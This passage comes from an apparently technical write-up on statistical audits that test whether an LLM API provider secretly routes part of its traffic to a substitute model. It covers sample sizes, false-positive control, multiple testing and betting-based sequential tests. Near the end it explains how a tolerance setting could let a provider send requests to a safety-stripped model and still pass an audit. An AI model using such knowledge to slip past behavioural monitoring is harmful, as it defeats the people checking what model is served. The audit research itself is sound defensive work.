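A real test misses some of the substitute's responses. If only a fraction q of them are atypical, each request produces a recognisable one with probability εq. The audit misses the dilution with probability (1 − εq)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εqm). Setting this bound equal to δ, the miss probability the auditor accepts, gives

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

With q = 0.5, a 5% share and δ = 5%, the auditor needs 120 requests, about twice as many as with perfect recognition. If the substitute were atypical only 10% of the time, the auditor would need 600. Reducing the miss probability δ adds fewer requests, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the number from 120 to 185.

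If the provider uses several substitutes, q is the average of their atypical-response rates, weighted by the traffic each one handles. Suppose one model takes 3% of requests and responds atypically 80% of the time, while another takes 2% and responds atypically 5% of the time. Together they give atypical responses to 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 2.5% of requests, so 120 requests are again enough. If the audit catches the provider, it will almost always be because of the first model. Catching the second model alone would take about 3,000 requests.

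### Honest responses that look suspicious

The calculation changes much more when the declared model also produces atypical responses. If an honest service gives atypical responses at a rate p₀ of 5%, an auditor who flags a service after one atypical response would flag 99.8% of honest services within 120 requests. The auditor therefore has to choose how many atypical responses to allow before flagging a service.

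Under dilution, the atypical rate is

p₁ = (1 − ε)p₀ + εq = p₀ + ε(q − p₀)

With p₀ = 5%, q = 0.5 and a 5% share, p₁ is 7.25%. The auditor has to distinguish this from 5%, and the difference of 2.25 percentage points is small compared with the chance variation in a short audit.

In m requests, an honest service produces mp₀ atypical responses on average, with a standard deviation of √(mp₀(1 − p₀)). A diluted service produces mp₁, with a standard deviation of √(mp₁(1 − p₁)). For large samples both counts follow bell curves. To keep false positives at 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average. For 95% power, it must also be 1.64 standard deviations below the diluted average. Writing these two multipliers as z_α and z_δ, the smallest sample that satisfies both conditions solves

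mp₀ + z_α√(mp₀(1 − p₀)) = mp₁ − z_δ√(mp₁(1 − p₁))

Dividing by √m, rearranging and squaring gives

m = [z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_δ√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / [ε²(q − p₀)²]

The running example needs about 1,720 requests. Over that many requests, an honest service produces about 86 atypical responses and a diluted one produces about 125, so the threshold is set near 107.

The diluted share is squared in the denominator because the excess of atypical responses grows in proportion to the number of requests, m, while chance variation grows only with √m. If the share halves, the auditor needs about four times as many requests to detect the excess as reliably.

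| Diluted share | Perfect recognition | q = 0.5, p₀ = 0 | q = 0.5, p₀ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 60 | 480 |
| 5% | 59 | 120 | 1,720 |
| 1% | 299 | 600 | 38,300 |

The last column uses the bell-curve approximation, and exact binomial calculations give figures up to about a tenth higher. Going from a 10% share to a 1% share multiplies the number of requests needed by 10 in the first two columns and by about 80 in the last. At the $0.90 per audit response used earlier, the requests in the last column would cost about $1,550 for a 5% share and about $34,500 for a 1% share.

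These numbers are sensitive to q, which the auditor has to estimate. If the auditor plans for q = 0.5 but the true value is 0.4, an audit of 1,720 requests has only about 81% power, and reaching 95% power would take about 2,760 requests.

The auditor can also lower p₀ by raising the score at which a response counts as atypical. This lowers q too, but it can reduce p₀ by a much larger factor. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts p₀ from 5% to 0.1% and q from 0.5 to 0.3. The auditor now recognises fewer of the substitute's responses, but needs only about 390 requests instead of 1,720, because three atypical responses are enough to flag a service. IRIS searches a set of possible thresholds for the one that needs the fewest requests.

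### When the cost grows as 1/ε and when as 1/ε²

The main theorem in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* sets out when an audit can have the cheaper growth rate. Its first part is the formula ln(1/δ)/(εq) for an auditor who flags a service after any atypical response. The second part bounds that auditor's false-positive rate. Each of the m requests to an honest service produces an atypical response with probability p₀, so the chance of at least one is at most mp₀. To keep it below α, the auditor needs

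p₀ ≤ α/m

An audit that uses the 120 requests above can keep its false-positive rate to 1% only if p₀ is at most about 1 in 12,000. Showing that p₀ is that low takes far more than 120 reference responses.

According to the third part of the theorem, the number of requests needed grows as 1/ε if the auditor can find a threshold that the substitute still passes often and for which p₀ is much smaller than ε. In that case, recognisable substitute responses far outnumber honest false alarms. If no such threshold exists, the number grows as 1/ε².

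Which case applies depends on how quickly q falls as the auditor makes the threshold stricter. The paper describes this with an exponent κ, which means that q falls in proportion to p₀ raised to the power κ. The cost of the rule that flags any atypical response then grows as

m ∝ ε^(−1/(1 − κ))

At κ = 0, q stays the same however strict the threshold is, and the number of requests needed grows as 1/ε. At κ = 0.5, cutting p₀ a hundredfold cuts q tenfold, and the number of requests needed grows as 1/ε². As κ approaches 1, a stricter threshold excludes the substitute's atypical responses almost as fast as the honest ones, so it helps the auditor very little.

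The researchers measured κ with Qwen3-8B as the declared model, collecting about 3,000 responses from each model to each of two prompts. κ was close to 0 for the smaller Qwen3-4B and 0.13 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. At κ = 0.13, cutting p₀ from 5% to 0.1% lowers q from 0.5 to about 0.3, as in the example above. With the false-positive rate fixed, the researchers found that the number of requests needed for 95% power with these two substitutes scaled as ε to a power between −1.0 and −1.12, close to the prediction. They also tried Qwen3-8B itself as the substitute, at temperature 0.9 instead of 1. Its κ was close to 1, and 256 requests did not give 95% power at any share.

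For some substitutes, no better test can avoid the 1/ε² cost. The argument starts from the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the substitute's distribution of responses is from the declared model's:

χ²(R‖P) = Σ (R(y) − P(y))² / P(y)

The sum runs over all possible responses y. A diluted service differs from P by ε(R − P), and the divergence squares this difference, so the service's divergence from P is ε²χ²(R‖P). This limits how much evidence each request can contribute. The theorem's proof shows that any test with false-positive rate α and miss probability δ needs at least

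m ≥ (1 − α − δ)² / (ε²χ²(R‖P))

Suppose a compressed copy is so close to the original that χ² is 0.01. With the running example's error rates, an auditor needs at least 89 requests even if the copy answers all of them, and at least 35,000 if it answers 5%. These minimums hold however the auditor scores those responses.

For substitutes that are easier to recognise, the floor is too low to use for planning. If the auditor records only whether each response is atypical, with p₀ = 5% and q = 0.5, then χ² is about 4.3 and the floor is 83 requests, far below the 1,720 that the counting test needs. A more realistic figure is about 1,480, which is the theorem's estimate for the best test when ε is small, (z_α + z_δ)²/(ε²χ²).

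Each prompt has its own floor, which is lower when the models differ more on that prompt. The floor disappears if χ² is infinite, which happens when the substitute sometimes produces a response that the declared model never produces.

Even for an easily recognised substitute, the 1/ε rule usually holds only over a range of shares. With p₀ = 0.1% and q = 0.3, a 5% share adds about 15 atypical responses for every one that an honest service would produce. A 0.1% share adds only about 0.3, so the auditor must again look for a small excess in a noisy count. The researchers therefore call the 1/ε rule a measured regime, not a guarantee for arbitrarily small shares.

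Statisticians studied this kind of problem long before anyone applied it to language models. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) addresses sparse mixtures, in which most observations come from one distribution and a small fraction come from another.

### Power measured on real responses

To measure the test's power, the researchers collected 10,200 responses from 17 models through the gateway OpenRouter and mixed them in known proportions. They built every diluted service this way and did not catch a gateway diluting its traffic. Each audit used 80 requests and flagged a service if the p-value was below 0.01.

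| Diluted share | Average power | Pairs with at least 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 31% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.96 | 87% |

With 80 requests, the audit usually catches a provider that diverts 30% of its traffic but misses about nine in ten providers that divert 5%. The test uses a fixed threshold that classes about 5% of honest responses as atypical, so the number of requests it needs grows as 1/ε². The calculation above would therefore predict its low power at a 5% share.

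The averages exclude 54 of the 272 pairs as too similar to audit reliably. In these pairs, the substitute's atypical rate was less than 15 percentage points above the declared model's. Five declared models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accounted for 48 of them. If the excluded pairs count as failures, the share of pairs with at least 95% power against 30% dilution falls from 64% to 51%.

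A pair of models can pass the similarity check and still be hard to audit. With p₀ = 5%, a substitute that just qualifies has q = 0.2, and detecting it at a 5% share would take about 14,000 requests. The average is also a poor guide to any particular pair. The audit never detected GPT-4o-mini when it answered 30% of the requests meant for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but always detected Qwen3-235B when it answered the same share of requests meant for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

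*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also reports figures that look much better, with a 5% share detected in about 64 requests, 10% in 32, 20% in 16 and 40% in 8. These follow the 1/ε rule, but "detected" here means an AUROC of 0.95. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier to interpret AUROCs, a test with that AUROC would have only 50% power at a 1% false-positive rate. The figures are also medians over pairs of models, so they show how the number of requests grows as the share shrinks but are too low to use as sample sizes for an audit.

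Another experiment tested the whole planning process. The researchers estimated p₀ and q for each pair, calculated the number of requests needed to detect a 30% share with 90% power at a 5% false-positive rate, and then ran the audits. The plans averaged 112 requests. Actual power averaged 73%, and only 18% of the pairs for which a plan was possible reached the 90% target. The researchers attribute the shortfall to having only about 33 calibration responses per pair from which to estimate the rates. An auditor with so little data should plan for a q below the estimate and treat the calculated sample size as a minimum.

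### Estimating the diluted share

After flagging a service, an auditor will want to know how much of its traffic went elsewhere. If f is the observed atypical rate and the auditor knows the substitute, the estimate from the section on reference samples applies:

ε̂ = (f − p₀) / (q − p₀)

Suppose 125 of 1,720 responses are atypical, so f is about 7.3%. With p₀ = 5% and q = 50%, the estimated share is 5.0%.

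The interval around this estimate has to allow for errors in all three rates. The researchers use the delta method, which works out how much a small error in each input would move the result. If the auditor estimates the rates from separate samples, the variance is approximately

Var(ε̂) ≈ [Var(f) + (1 − ε)²Var(p₀) + ε²Var(q)] / (q − p₀)²

An error in p₀ matters almost as much as one in f, but an error in q matters little when the share is small, because ε² multiplies it. If the auditor knew p₀ and q exactly, the 95% interval in this example would run from 2.3% to 7.8%. If p₀ came from 3,000 reference responses and q from 500 responses by the substitute, the interval would run from 1.8% to 8.3%.

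Both intervals exclude zero, so the auditor can reject the claim that the declared model answers every request, but can't tell whether the diverted share is above or below 5%. Measuring a 5% share to within one percentage point would take about 12,800 audit requests, even if p₀ and q were known exactly. Detecting that a provider diverts some traffic therefore takes far fewer requests than measuring how much it diverts.

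On the researchers' mixtures of 17 models, the estimates averaged 11%, 20%, 30% and 50% for true shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The intervals were slightly too narrow. The 95% intervals contained the true share 92% to 93% of the time, and the 90% intervals contained it 86% to 87% of the time. When the researchers ignored the uncertainty in p₀ and q, the 90% intervals contained the true share only 79% to 86% of the time.

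A single audit can be much further off than average. In three live tests with known substitutes, the researchers sent 30% of requests to the substitute and used 80 requests to estimate the share. The estimates were 26%, 30% and 43%.

When there are several substitutes, the auditor can estimate each one's share only if their responses differ enough from one another. If the classifier cannot distinguish two substitutes, any split between them fits the data equally well, so the auditor can estimate only their combined share.

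### An unknown substitute

If the auditor doesn't know which model the provider used, q is unknown and the same data fit many shares. Suppose p₀ is 5% and, ignoring sampling error, the service's atypical rate is 7.25%.

| If the substitute's atypical rate (q) is | the diluted share is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 7.25% | 100% |

As before, setting q to 1 gives the lower bound, here 2.4%. But the share could be as high as 100%, since a substitute that is atypical 7.25% of the time could be answering every request. Sending more requests would give a more precise estimate of the 7.25% but wouldn't narrow this range.

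The lower bound can be far below the true share. When the researchers tested it with each substitute missing from the library, the bound averaged 20% for a true share of 30% and 34% for a true share of 50%. It is still useful for checking a provider's claim that it diverts no requests, because any bound clearly above zero refutes that claim.

No such result can confirm the claim, because a service whose atypical rate is exactly p₀ may be honest or may be sending all its traffic to a substitute with q equal to p₀. A substitute can also be atypical less often than the declared model. The researchers found some declared models whose responses were so undistinctive that other models' responses hardly ever crossed the threshold. Diverting traffic to such a substitute would lower the service's atypical rate and make it look better than an honest service.

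An auditor can put an upper limit on the share only by assuming something about the substitute. If every model the provider could plausibly use has a q of at least 0.3, an observed rate of 7.25% means a share of at most 9%. A regulator could use the same kind of assumption to decide whether to accept a provider's claim that its share is below 5%. If q is at least 0.5 and p₀ is 5%, about 1,220 requests would give an honest service a 95% chance of passing, with a 5% risk of accepting a service whose share is exactly 5%. But if the provider used a close compressed copy, q would be lower than assumed, and the audit could accept the claim even with almost all of the traffic diverted.

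### A declared fallback of 5%

Suppose a developer says that a declared fallback answers at most 5% of requests, and the auditor wants to catch a service where the figure is really 10%. Even with perfect recognition, the auditor can no longer flag the service after one fallback response, because the claim allows some. The task is to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 5%, and the formula for two rates gives

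m = (2.33√(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.64√(0.10 × 0.90))² / 0.05² ≈ 400

A service at the promised limit of 5% produces about 20 fallback responses in 400 requests, and one at 10% produces about 40. Detecting a 10% share took only 29 requests when the claimed share was zero. If the claim is about sessions, as Anthropic's was for Fable 5, the auditor needs 400 sessions, however many requests each contains.

The number of requests needed rises steeply as the true share gets closer to the allowance. It takes about 2,150 requests to distinguish 7% from 5%, and about 8,060 to distinguish 6% from 5%. An auditor should therefore decide beforehand the smallest breach worth detecting.

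Financial auditors face the same problem when they expect some deviations. The AICPA table gives a sample size of only 116 when the expected rate is 5% and the highest tolerable rate is 10%, but its method controls only the risk of wrongly accepting a company. The auditor accepts a company with six deviations or fewer, so one whose true rate is 5% will be wrongly rejected about 36% of the time. Most of the difference between 116 and 400 comes from making wrongful rejections rare too. Where the expected and tolerable rates are closer together, the guide gives no sample size and says it would be too large to be cost-effective for most audits.

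An auditor who has to recognise the fallback from its text needs more requests. With p₀ = 5% and q = 0.5, the atypical rates are 7.25% at a 5% share and 9.5% at a 10% share, and distinguishing them takes about 2,330 requests. If the substitute is unknown, the audit cannot distinguish the two shares at all, because a service diverting the permitted 5% to a model that is always atypical would have a rate of 9.75%, higher than the 9.5% at a 10% share. If q is 0.5 but the auditor does not know this, the auditor could not refute the claim of a 5% share until the true share passed about 10.6%.

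Labels on the fallback responses make the problem easier, because the auditor can check the allowance and the unlabelled responses separately. In a sample of 1,810 requests, about 90 responses should carry the fallback's label. If the true labelled share were a little over 7%, counting labels would reliably show that it exceeded the allowance, without the auditor having to recognise any model from its text. The other 1,720 responses should all come from the declared model. Because the claimed share of other models among them is zero, they are enough to catch a substitute with q = 0.5 that produces 5% of the unlabelled responses.

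## Fixing the false-positive rate before the audit

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the auditor fixes the threshold for flagging the service, the number of requests, and the rule for when to stop before seeing any responses. The false-positive rate, α, is the probability that this whole procedure flags an honest service. If the auditor changes part of the procedure after looking at the responses, honest services get extra chances to fail, and the stated α no longer holds.

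### How late choices inflate false accusations

In the running example, the auditor sends 1,720 requests, and an honest service gives about 86 atypical responses on average. By an exact binomial calculation, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 109, slightly above the earlier approximation. An honest service reaches 98 atypical responses about 10% of the time, but an auditor who already suspects the provider and sees 98 might decide that it was a sensible threshold all along. An auditor who always lowered the threshold to whatever above-average count came back would accuse about half of all honest services.

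Checking the results early also raises the false-positive rate. Suppose the auditor checks after every 172 requests and stops as soon as the count passes the 1% threshold for the number sent so far. Ten such checks raise the false-positive rate to about 4%. With no limit on the number of checks, the auditor would eventually flag every honest service, because a running count will at some point be more than any fixed number of standard deviations from its expected value.

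The temptation to extend a test is strongest when the result is borderline. In the live test on GPT-4o-mini described earlier, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports p-values between 0.003 and 0.01 after 80 requests, and clear detection from 160 onwards. The researchers had diluted that stream themselves, so extending the test could not lead to a false accusation. But an auditor who checks a real service at 80, 160 and 240 requests, using a 1% threshold each time, has an overall false-positive rate of about 2.3%.

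Testing several prompts separately can also raise the false-positive rate. IRIS has a main set of six prompts. An auditor who tests each one at a 1% false-positive rate and reports the most suspicious result will accuse 5.9% of honest services, if the results are independent.

New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires bias audits to be "statistically significant" but does not name the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur warn against reading this as a requirement to keep collecting data until the audit reaches significance. If the null hypothesis is that the employer complies, and the employer does comply, a correct test will seldom reach significance, however much data the auditor collects. If the auditor keeps testing until the result is significant, that result will be a false alarm.

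To fix the false-positive rate in advance, an auditor can write down the test plan before collecting any data. IRIS fixes its prompt, thresholds and number of requests before it sends anything to the suspect service. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) preregistered a test to detect resellers that hand a conversation to a cheaper model partway through. The plan limited the false-positive rate to 10%, and the measured rate on two closed models was 5.6%. An auditor cannot publish the whole plan in advance, since the provider would learn the prompts, but can publish a hash of it and release the plan with the verdict.

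A written plan controls the false-positive rate, α, only under the conditions in which the auditor measured honest behaviour. Tian set thresholds using fresh conversations and then applied them to long ones. Tests that asked for random values flagged an honest Claude Sonnet in 28% of the long sessions and an honest Gemma-3-27B in every one.

### Two designs with the same α

An auditor who has fixed α at 1% can still choose between the two designs from the previous section. The counting design compares the number of atypical responses with a measured p₀, and the number of responses it needs grows as 1/ε². The single-response design flags the service after any atypical response. The number of responses it needs grows only as 1/ε, but it requires p₀ to be at most α/m.

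In the running example, with q = 0.5, the second design needs 120 live requests and an honest rate of at most 1 in 12,000. To certify that rate at 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough reference responses, N, that a model right at the limit would produce no atypical ones only 5% of the time:

(1 − 1/12,000)ᴺ = 0.05

This gives N ≈ 36,000, and certification requires that none of the 36,000 be atypical. A model whose rate is above the limit then has less than a 5% chance of passing.

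Many models that meet the limit would also fail. A model right at 1 in 12,000 gives three atypical responses on average in a sample this large. A model has a 95% chance of giving none only if its true rate is about 1 in 700,000 or lower. The auditor could plan from the start to allow one atypical response, but would then need about 57,000 reference responses.

The first design needs about 1,720 live requests if the auditor knows p₀ exactly. Usually the auditor has to estimate p₀ from reference responses, and the error in that estimate adds to the chance variation in the audit. If the two samples are the same size, the audit then needs about 3,600 reference responses and 3,600 live responses.

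Assuming q = 0.5 for both designs favours the second, because a score threshold strict enough to exclude all but 1 in 12,000 honest responses will usually exclude some of the substitute's responses too. The exponent κ from the previous section describes how fast q falls. At κ = 0.13, the value measured when Qwen3-0.6B replaced Qwen3-8B, q falls from 0.5 to about 0.19. The auditor then needs about 310 live requests and, because α/m is smaller, about 93,000 reference responses. At κ = 0.5, the second design would need about 72,000 live requests, far more than the first design.

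| Flag the service at | Honest rate p₀ | q | Live requests | Reference responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a count well above the measured p₀ | about 5% | 0.5 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| three atypical responses | at most 0.1% | 0.3 | 390 | 3,000, none atypical |
| one atypical response | at most 1 in 12,000 | 0.5 | 120 | 36,000, none atypical |
| one atypical response, κ = 0.13 | at most 1 in 31,000 | 0.19 | 310 | 93,000, none atypical |

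The second row is a compromise based on the stricter threshold considered earlier. Waiting for three atypical responses instead of one cuts the reference sample from 36,000 to 3,000, but the model again needs a true rate well below the limit to pass.

The counting design is cheaper for a single audit, but the single-response design is cheaper for ten audits that reuse the same reference sample. At the earlier prices of $0.90 per audit response and $0.10 per reference response, one audit with the single-response design costs about $3,700, of which $108 is for the live requests and $3,600 is for the reference sample. The counting design costs about $2,800 if the auditor collects three reference responses for every audit response. Ten audits of the same model with the same prompt cost about $4,700 with the single-response design. With the counting design, they would cost more than $15,000 in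 live requests alone, even if p₀ were known exactly.

### How well calibration controlled false positives

The IRIS paper calculates how many live requests a reference sample can support when a single atypical response flags the service. At α = 5%, an audit can be certified for at most 16 requests with 1,000 reference responses, 50 with 3,000 and 166 with 10,000. At α = 1%, the limits fall to 3, 10 and 33 requests. These are all best cases, because they assume no reference response is atypical. The paper concludes that a few thousand reference responses are enough to certify audits for diluted shares of about 10% or more, and that smaller shares need tens of thousands.

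The researchers also tried calibrating with only 1,000 responses. With a prompt for 16 random bits, the audit flagged honest service 9% to 14% of the time, well above the intended rate. With a prompt for eight random digits, it flagged honest service at most 4% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to strings that the model repeats often. Identical strings get identical scores, so a small change in the score threshold can reclassify many responses at once.

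Sending more requests to the service does not correct a calibration error and can make false positives more common. Suppose the auditor measures p₀ as 5% but the true rate is 5.5%. With a threshold meant to give at most 1% false positives, the audit flags a service running the tested version about 1.5% of the time with 200 requests and about 7% of the time with 1,720. The larger sample makes the half-point error easier to detect, and the auditor attributes it to the provider.

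In IRIS's test for full substitution, the false-positive rate also rose with the number of responses. At a nominal rate of 5%, the audit based on 16 random bits flagged honest service 5% of the time after four responses and 12% after 32. For single random digits, the rate rose from 6% to 18%. An auditor who makes more live requests therefore also has to improve the calibration.

### Averages that hide bad cases

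In IRIS's main test, the false-positive rate averaged 1.7% across 218 pairs of models but reached 55.7% for the worst pair. The median was zero, so for at least half the pairs the audit never flagged honest service. The rate was above 5% for 7.8% of pairs, or about 17 of them. A developer whose model is in one of those pairs faces a much higher risk of being wrongly flagged than the average suggests.

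In some cases, p₀ had been treated as zero in the audit. To correct this, the researchers replaced the test with an exact binomial test that uses an upper confidence bound on p₀ instead of the estimate. For a sample with no atypical responses, the bound was about 2.3%.

| | Original test | Exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean false-positive rate | 1.7% | 0.65% |
| 95th percentile over pairs | 9.0% | 1.8% |
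| Pairs above 5% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Worst pair | 55.7% | 39% |
| Average power at a 30% share | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The change helped most pairs with a modest loss of power, but it did not fix the worst one. For that pair, the sample used to measure p₀ contained no atypical responses, while 6.2% of the honest responses kept for the audit were atypical. With no atypical responses, a bound of 2.3% implies a sample of about 100. If the true rate were 6.2%, a sample of that size would contain no atypical responses only about 0.2% of the time. Either the split was extremely unlucky or the two sets of responses differed in some way. A confidence bound on p₀ protects against ordinary sampling variation, but not against either of these.

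The planned audits described in the previous section reached their target of 90% power on only 17.8% of the 258 feasible pairs, and on 12.6% when the planned share was 20% instead of 30%. The false-positive rate averaged 1.3%, below the limit of 5%, but it exceeded the limit for a tenth of pairs and reached 47.5% for one.

Part of the cause was how the plan chose its threshold. It tried four score thresholds for each pair and kept the one that appeared to need the fewest requests, which favours thresholds whose estimated rates are too optimistic. The researchers corrected for this by requiring a higher confidence level for each threshold. At a 20% target share, the worst false-positive rate fell to 3.2%, and the average number of requests rose from 151 to 223.

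Fixing one threshold in advance, without the correction, did not keep false-positive rates within the limit. About 18% of pairs exceeded it, and the worst rates were between 76% and 93%. Choosing a threshold in advance stops the auditor from adjusting it later, but it cannot make up for measuring p₀ on only about 33 responses.

An audit method should report its worst cases along with its average. *API-TAIL* gives the largest false-alarm rate over 26 honest endpoints, 17 serving Qwen and nine serving Gemma. Across its four sets of tests, the maximum ranged from 0.2% to 6.9%, below the 10% limit. The researchers also redrew the calibration data 20 times, and the method stayed within that limit every time.

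### Many audits, many chances to be wrong

A 1% false-positive rate applies to one audit. A regulator that audits ten honest services every month for a year runs 120 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

False alarms accumulate quickly with automated monitoring. Testing 189 endpoints hourly for four months, with a 1% false-positive rate per test, would produce more than 5,000 false alarms. Cen and Alur note that using fresh data for every audit does not solve this problem, and that the problem gets harder when nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be, or when earlier results determine whether to run another.

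The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 120 audits at 1%, the auditor sets the false-positive rate for each audit at 0.0083%. For the counting design with a known p₀, this raises the number of live requests from 1,720 to about 3,070. For the single-response design, the permitted honest rate falls 120-fold, so certification would take about 4.3 million reference responses. An auditor with many services to check therefore has a strong reason to prefer the counting design.

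The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but sometimes flags more services. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/120, the second with α/119, and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold and flags the services before it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor compares the i-th smallest p-value with iα/120, finds the last one at or below its threshold, and flags that service and all those before it.

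Suppose the three smallest p-values in 120 audits are 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, the rest are large, and α is 5%. Bonferroni and Holm flag the first two services, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags all three. Benjamini–Hochberg, the looser rule, suits a regulator deciding where to investigate next. The stricter Bonferroni and Holm rules are more appropriate for public accusations because each false accusation does damage on its own.

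A planned second audit may take fewer requests than any of these corrections. If the auditor flags a service only when it fails two independent audits, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of any false alarm among 120 honest services is about 1.2%. Only 1% of honest services need the second audit, so it adds an average of about 17 requests per honest service. Power falls from 95% to about 90%, though a larger second audit could partly restore it. The second audit also needs fresh reference responses, or both audits will tend to make the same mistake.

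When several tests concern the same service, the auditor can merge their p-values into a single verdict. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes an audit that sends 250 requests, 50 for each of five prompts, and combines the five p-values with the Cauchy method:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[(0.5 − pᵢ)π]

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

Very small p-values dominate the sum. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the combined p-value is about 0.005, five times what the strongest result would give alone. The audit was run 1,000 times on each of 240 pairs of models, always with full substitution. Even for the hardest pair, the average combined p-value was about 0.005. That average is good evidence that the audit detects full substitution, but it does not measure how often an honest service's combined p-value would fall below a given threshold.

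Tian instead combines evidence from the turns of a conversation. The test ranks the service's reply to each turn among the official model's replies to the same conversation history, converts the rank to a p-value, and sums the logarithms of the p-values using Fisher's method. Combining turns is necessary because a reply from the official model comes last a fifth of the time when there are four reference replies, so a test of one turn at α = 5% can have at most 25% power. With four turns and 16 reference replies, the test detected 81% of substitutions.

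Corrections for multiple comparisons also matter when researchers test an audit method itself. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a paper on auditing the confidence that models express, one audit rejected a true null hypothesis 6.3% of the time in one run and 4.7% in another with a different random seed. The excess in the first run was not statistically significant after a Holm correction. Someone who checks hundreds of settings should expect a few to look bad by chance. IRIS's worst rate of 55.7% comes from 400 simulated audits, so it is too large to attribute to chance.

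In continuous auditing, even a tiny false-positive rate per request adds up. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a method in which the provider supplies proofs of how it computed selected responses. It puts the false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 100,000 per request and considers a workload of about 3,000 audited requests a day. If the audit failed a provider over a single flagged request, an honest provider could face up to a 3% chance of a false alarm each day and 59% over a month. The paper's tests produced no false positives, but they covered only thousands of requests, too few to measure such a small rate directly. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 honestly served requests without a false positive.

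### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

A sequential test lets the auditor look after every response and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the false-positive rate at or below α. One way to build such a test is to treat the audit as a series of bets against the provider's honesty. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Each response multiplies it by a factor S, chosen so that the expected value of S is at most 1 if the service is honest:

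Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × Sₜ

If the provider is running the tested version, the auditor's wealth does not grow on average, whatever bets the auditor places. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the betting continues. To keep the false-positive rate to at most 1%, the auditor flags the service only when wealth reaches 100.

In the running example, 5% of responses from an honest service are atypical, compared with 7.25% from the diluted service. The auditor can multiply wealth by 7.25/5 = 1.45 after each atypical response and by 92.75/95 ≈ 0.976 after each ordinary one. For an honest service, the average factor is 0.05 × 1.45 + 0.95 × 0.976, which is 1. For the diluted service, wealth tends to grow and reaches 100 after about 1,000 requests on average, while the fixed design always uses 1,720.

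The test saves requests only when the service is diluted. An honest service gives the auditor no reason to stop, so the test needs a maximum length. With a maximum of 1,720 requests, power is about 87%, and reaching 95% takes a maximum of about 2,400. An auditor who expects most services to be honest will therefore send more requests in total with this test than with a fixed sample, unless the plan includes a rule for stopping early when a service looks honest. The guarantee still depends on p₀, because if the true honest rate is above 5%, an honest service makes the auditor's wealth grow on average.

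*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2025) presents a betting test for a regulator who has certified a model and wants to know whether its behaviour has changed. The auditor sends each prompt to both the certified model and the current one, and a scoring program rates both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier answers which scores are typical of each model, and the auditor bets on its predictions for the next batch. The network trains on each batch only after the auditor has bet on it, which keeps the bet fair.

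Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, saving ten altered versions of each along the way. At α = 5%, the test detected even the versions of Llama closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it detected more heavily altered ones with fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

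They also compared their test with a standard one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every 25 prompts up to 4,000. The standard test raised false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%) for each of two models and in none of 24 for the third. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce two or more in 24 runs about a third of the time, so this experiment is weak evidence against the standard test. A much stronger reason to distrust it is that repeating a test on accumulating data raises the chance of a false alarm.

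A regulator may not care about very small changes in behaviour, so the test includes a tolerance, d. If b is the certified model's score and b′ is the current model's, the factor for one prompt is

S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / eᵈ

The test measures the distance between two models as the largest average gap, φ(b) − φ(b′), over all permitted networks φ. If the true distance is at most d, the numerator averages at most 1 + d. This is never more than eᵈ, so the expected factor is at most 1 and Ville's inequality still applies. A change within the tolerance d therefore triggers an alarm with probability at most α.

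The auditor has to choose the tolerance d before the test, and Richter and colleagues suggest basing it on a change that everyone would accept. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which was 0.0038. At this tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama that they had trained further on unrelated tasks. For translation, they used the distance between the model given a plain instruction and the same model also given worked examples. The test then distinguished Llama 3 8B from Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

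The same approach gave the opposite result with larger models. Worked examples improved Llama 3 70B's translations so much that the tolerance rose to 0.0604. Aya-23-35B, a different developer's model, then passed as an acceptable version of Llama in all ten runs. That may be fine for someone who cares only about translation quality, but it would be a serious failure for an identity audit.

A tolerance can also let a provider send some requests to a substitute model and still pass the audit. If the provider sends a share ε of requests to the substitute, the distance between the service and the declared model is only ε times the distance between the two models. Richter and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.076 between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less. With a tolerance of 0.0038, a provider could send 5% of requests to that version and stay within it. An auditor testing a claim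 that all requests go to the declared model should set the tolerance to zero.

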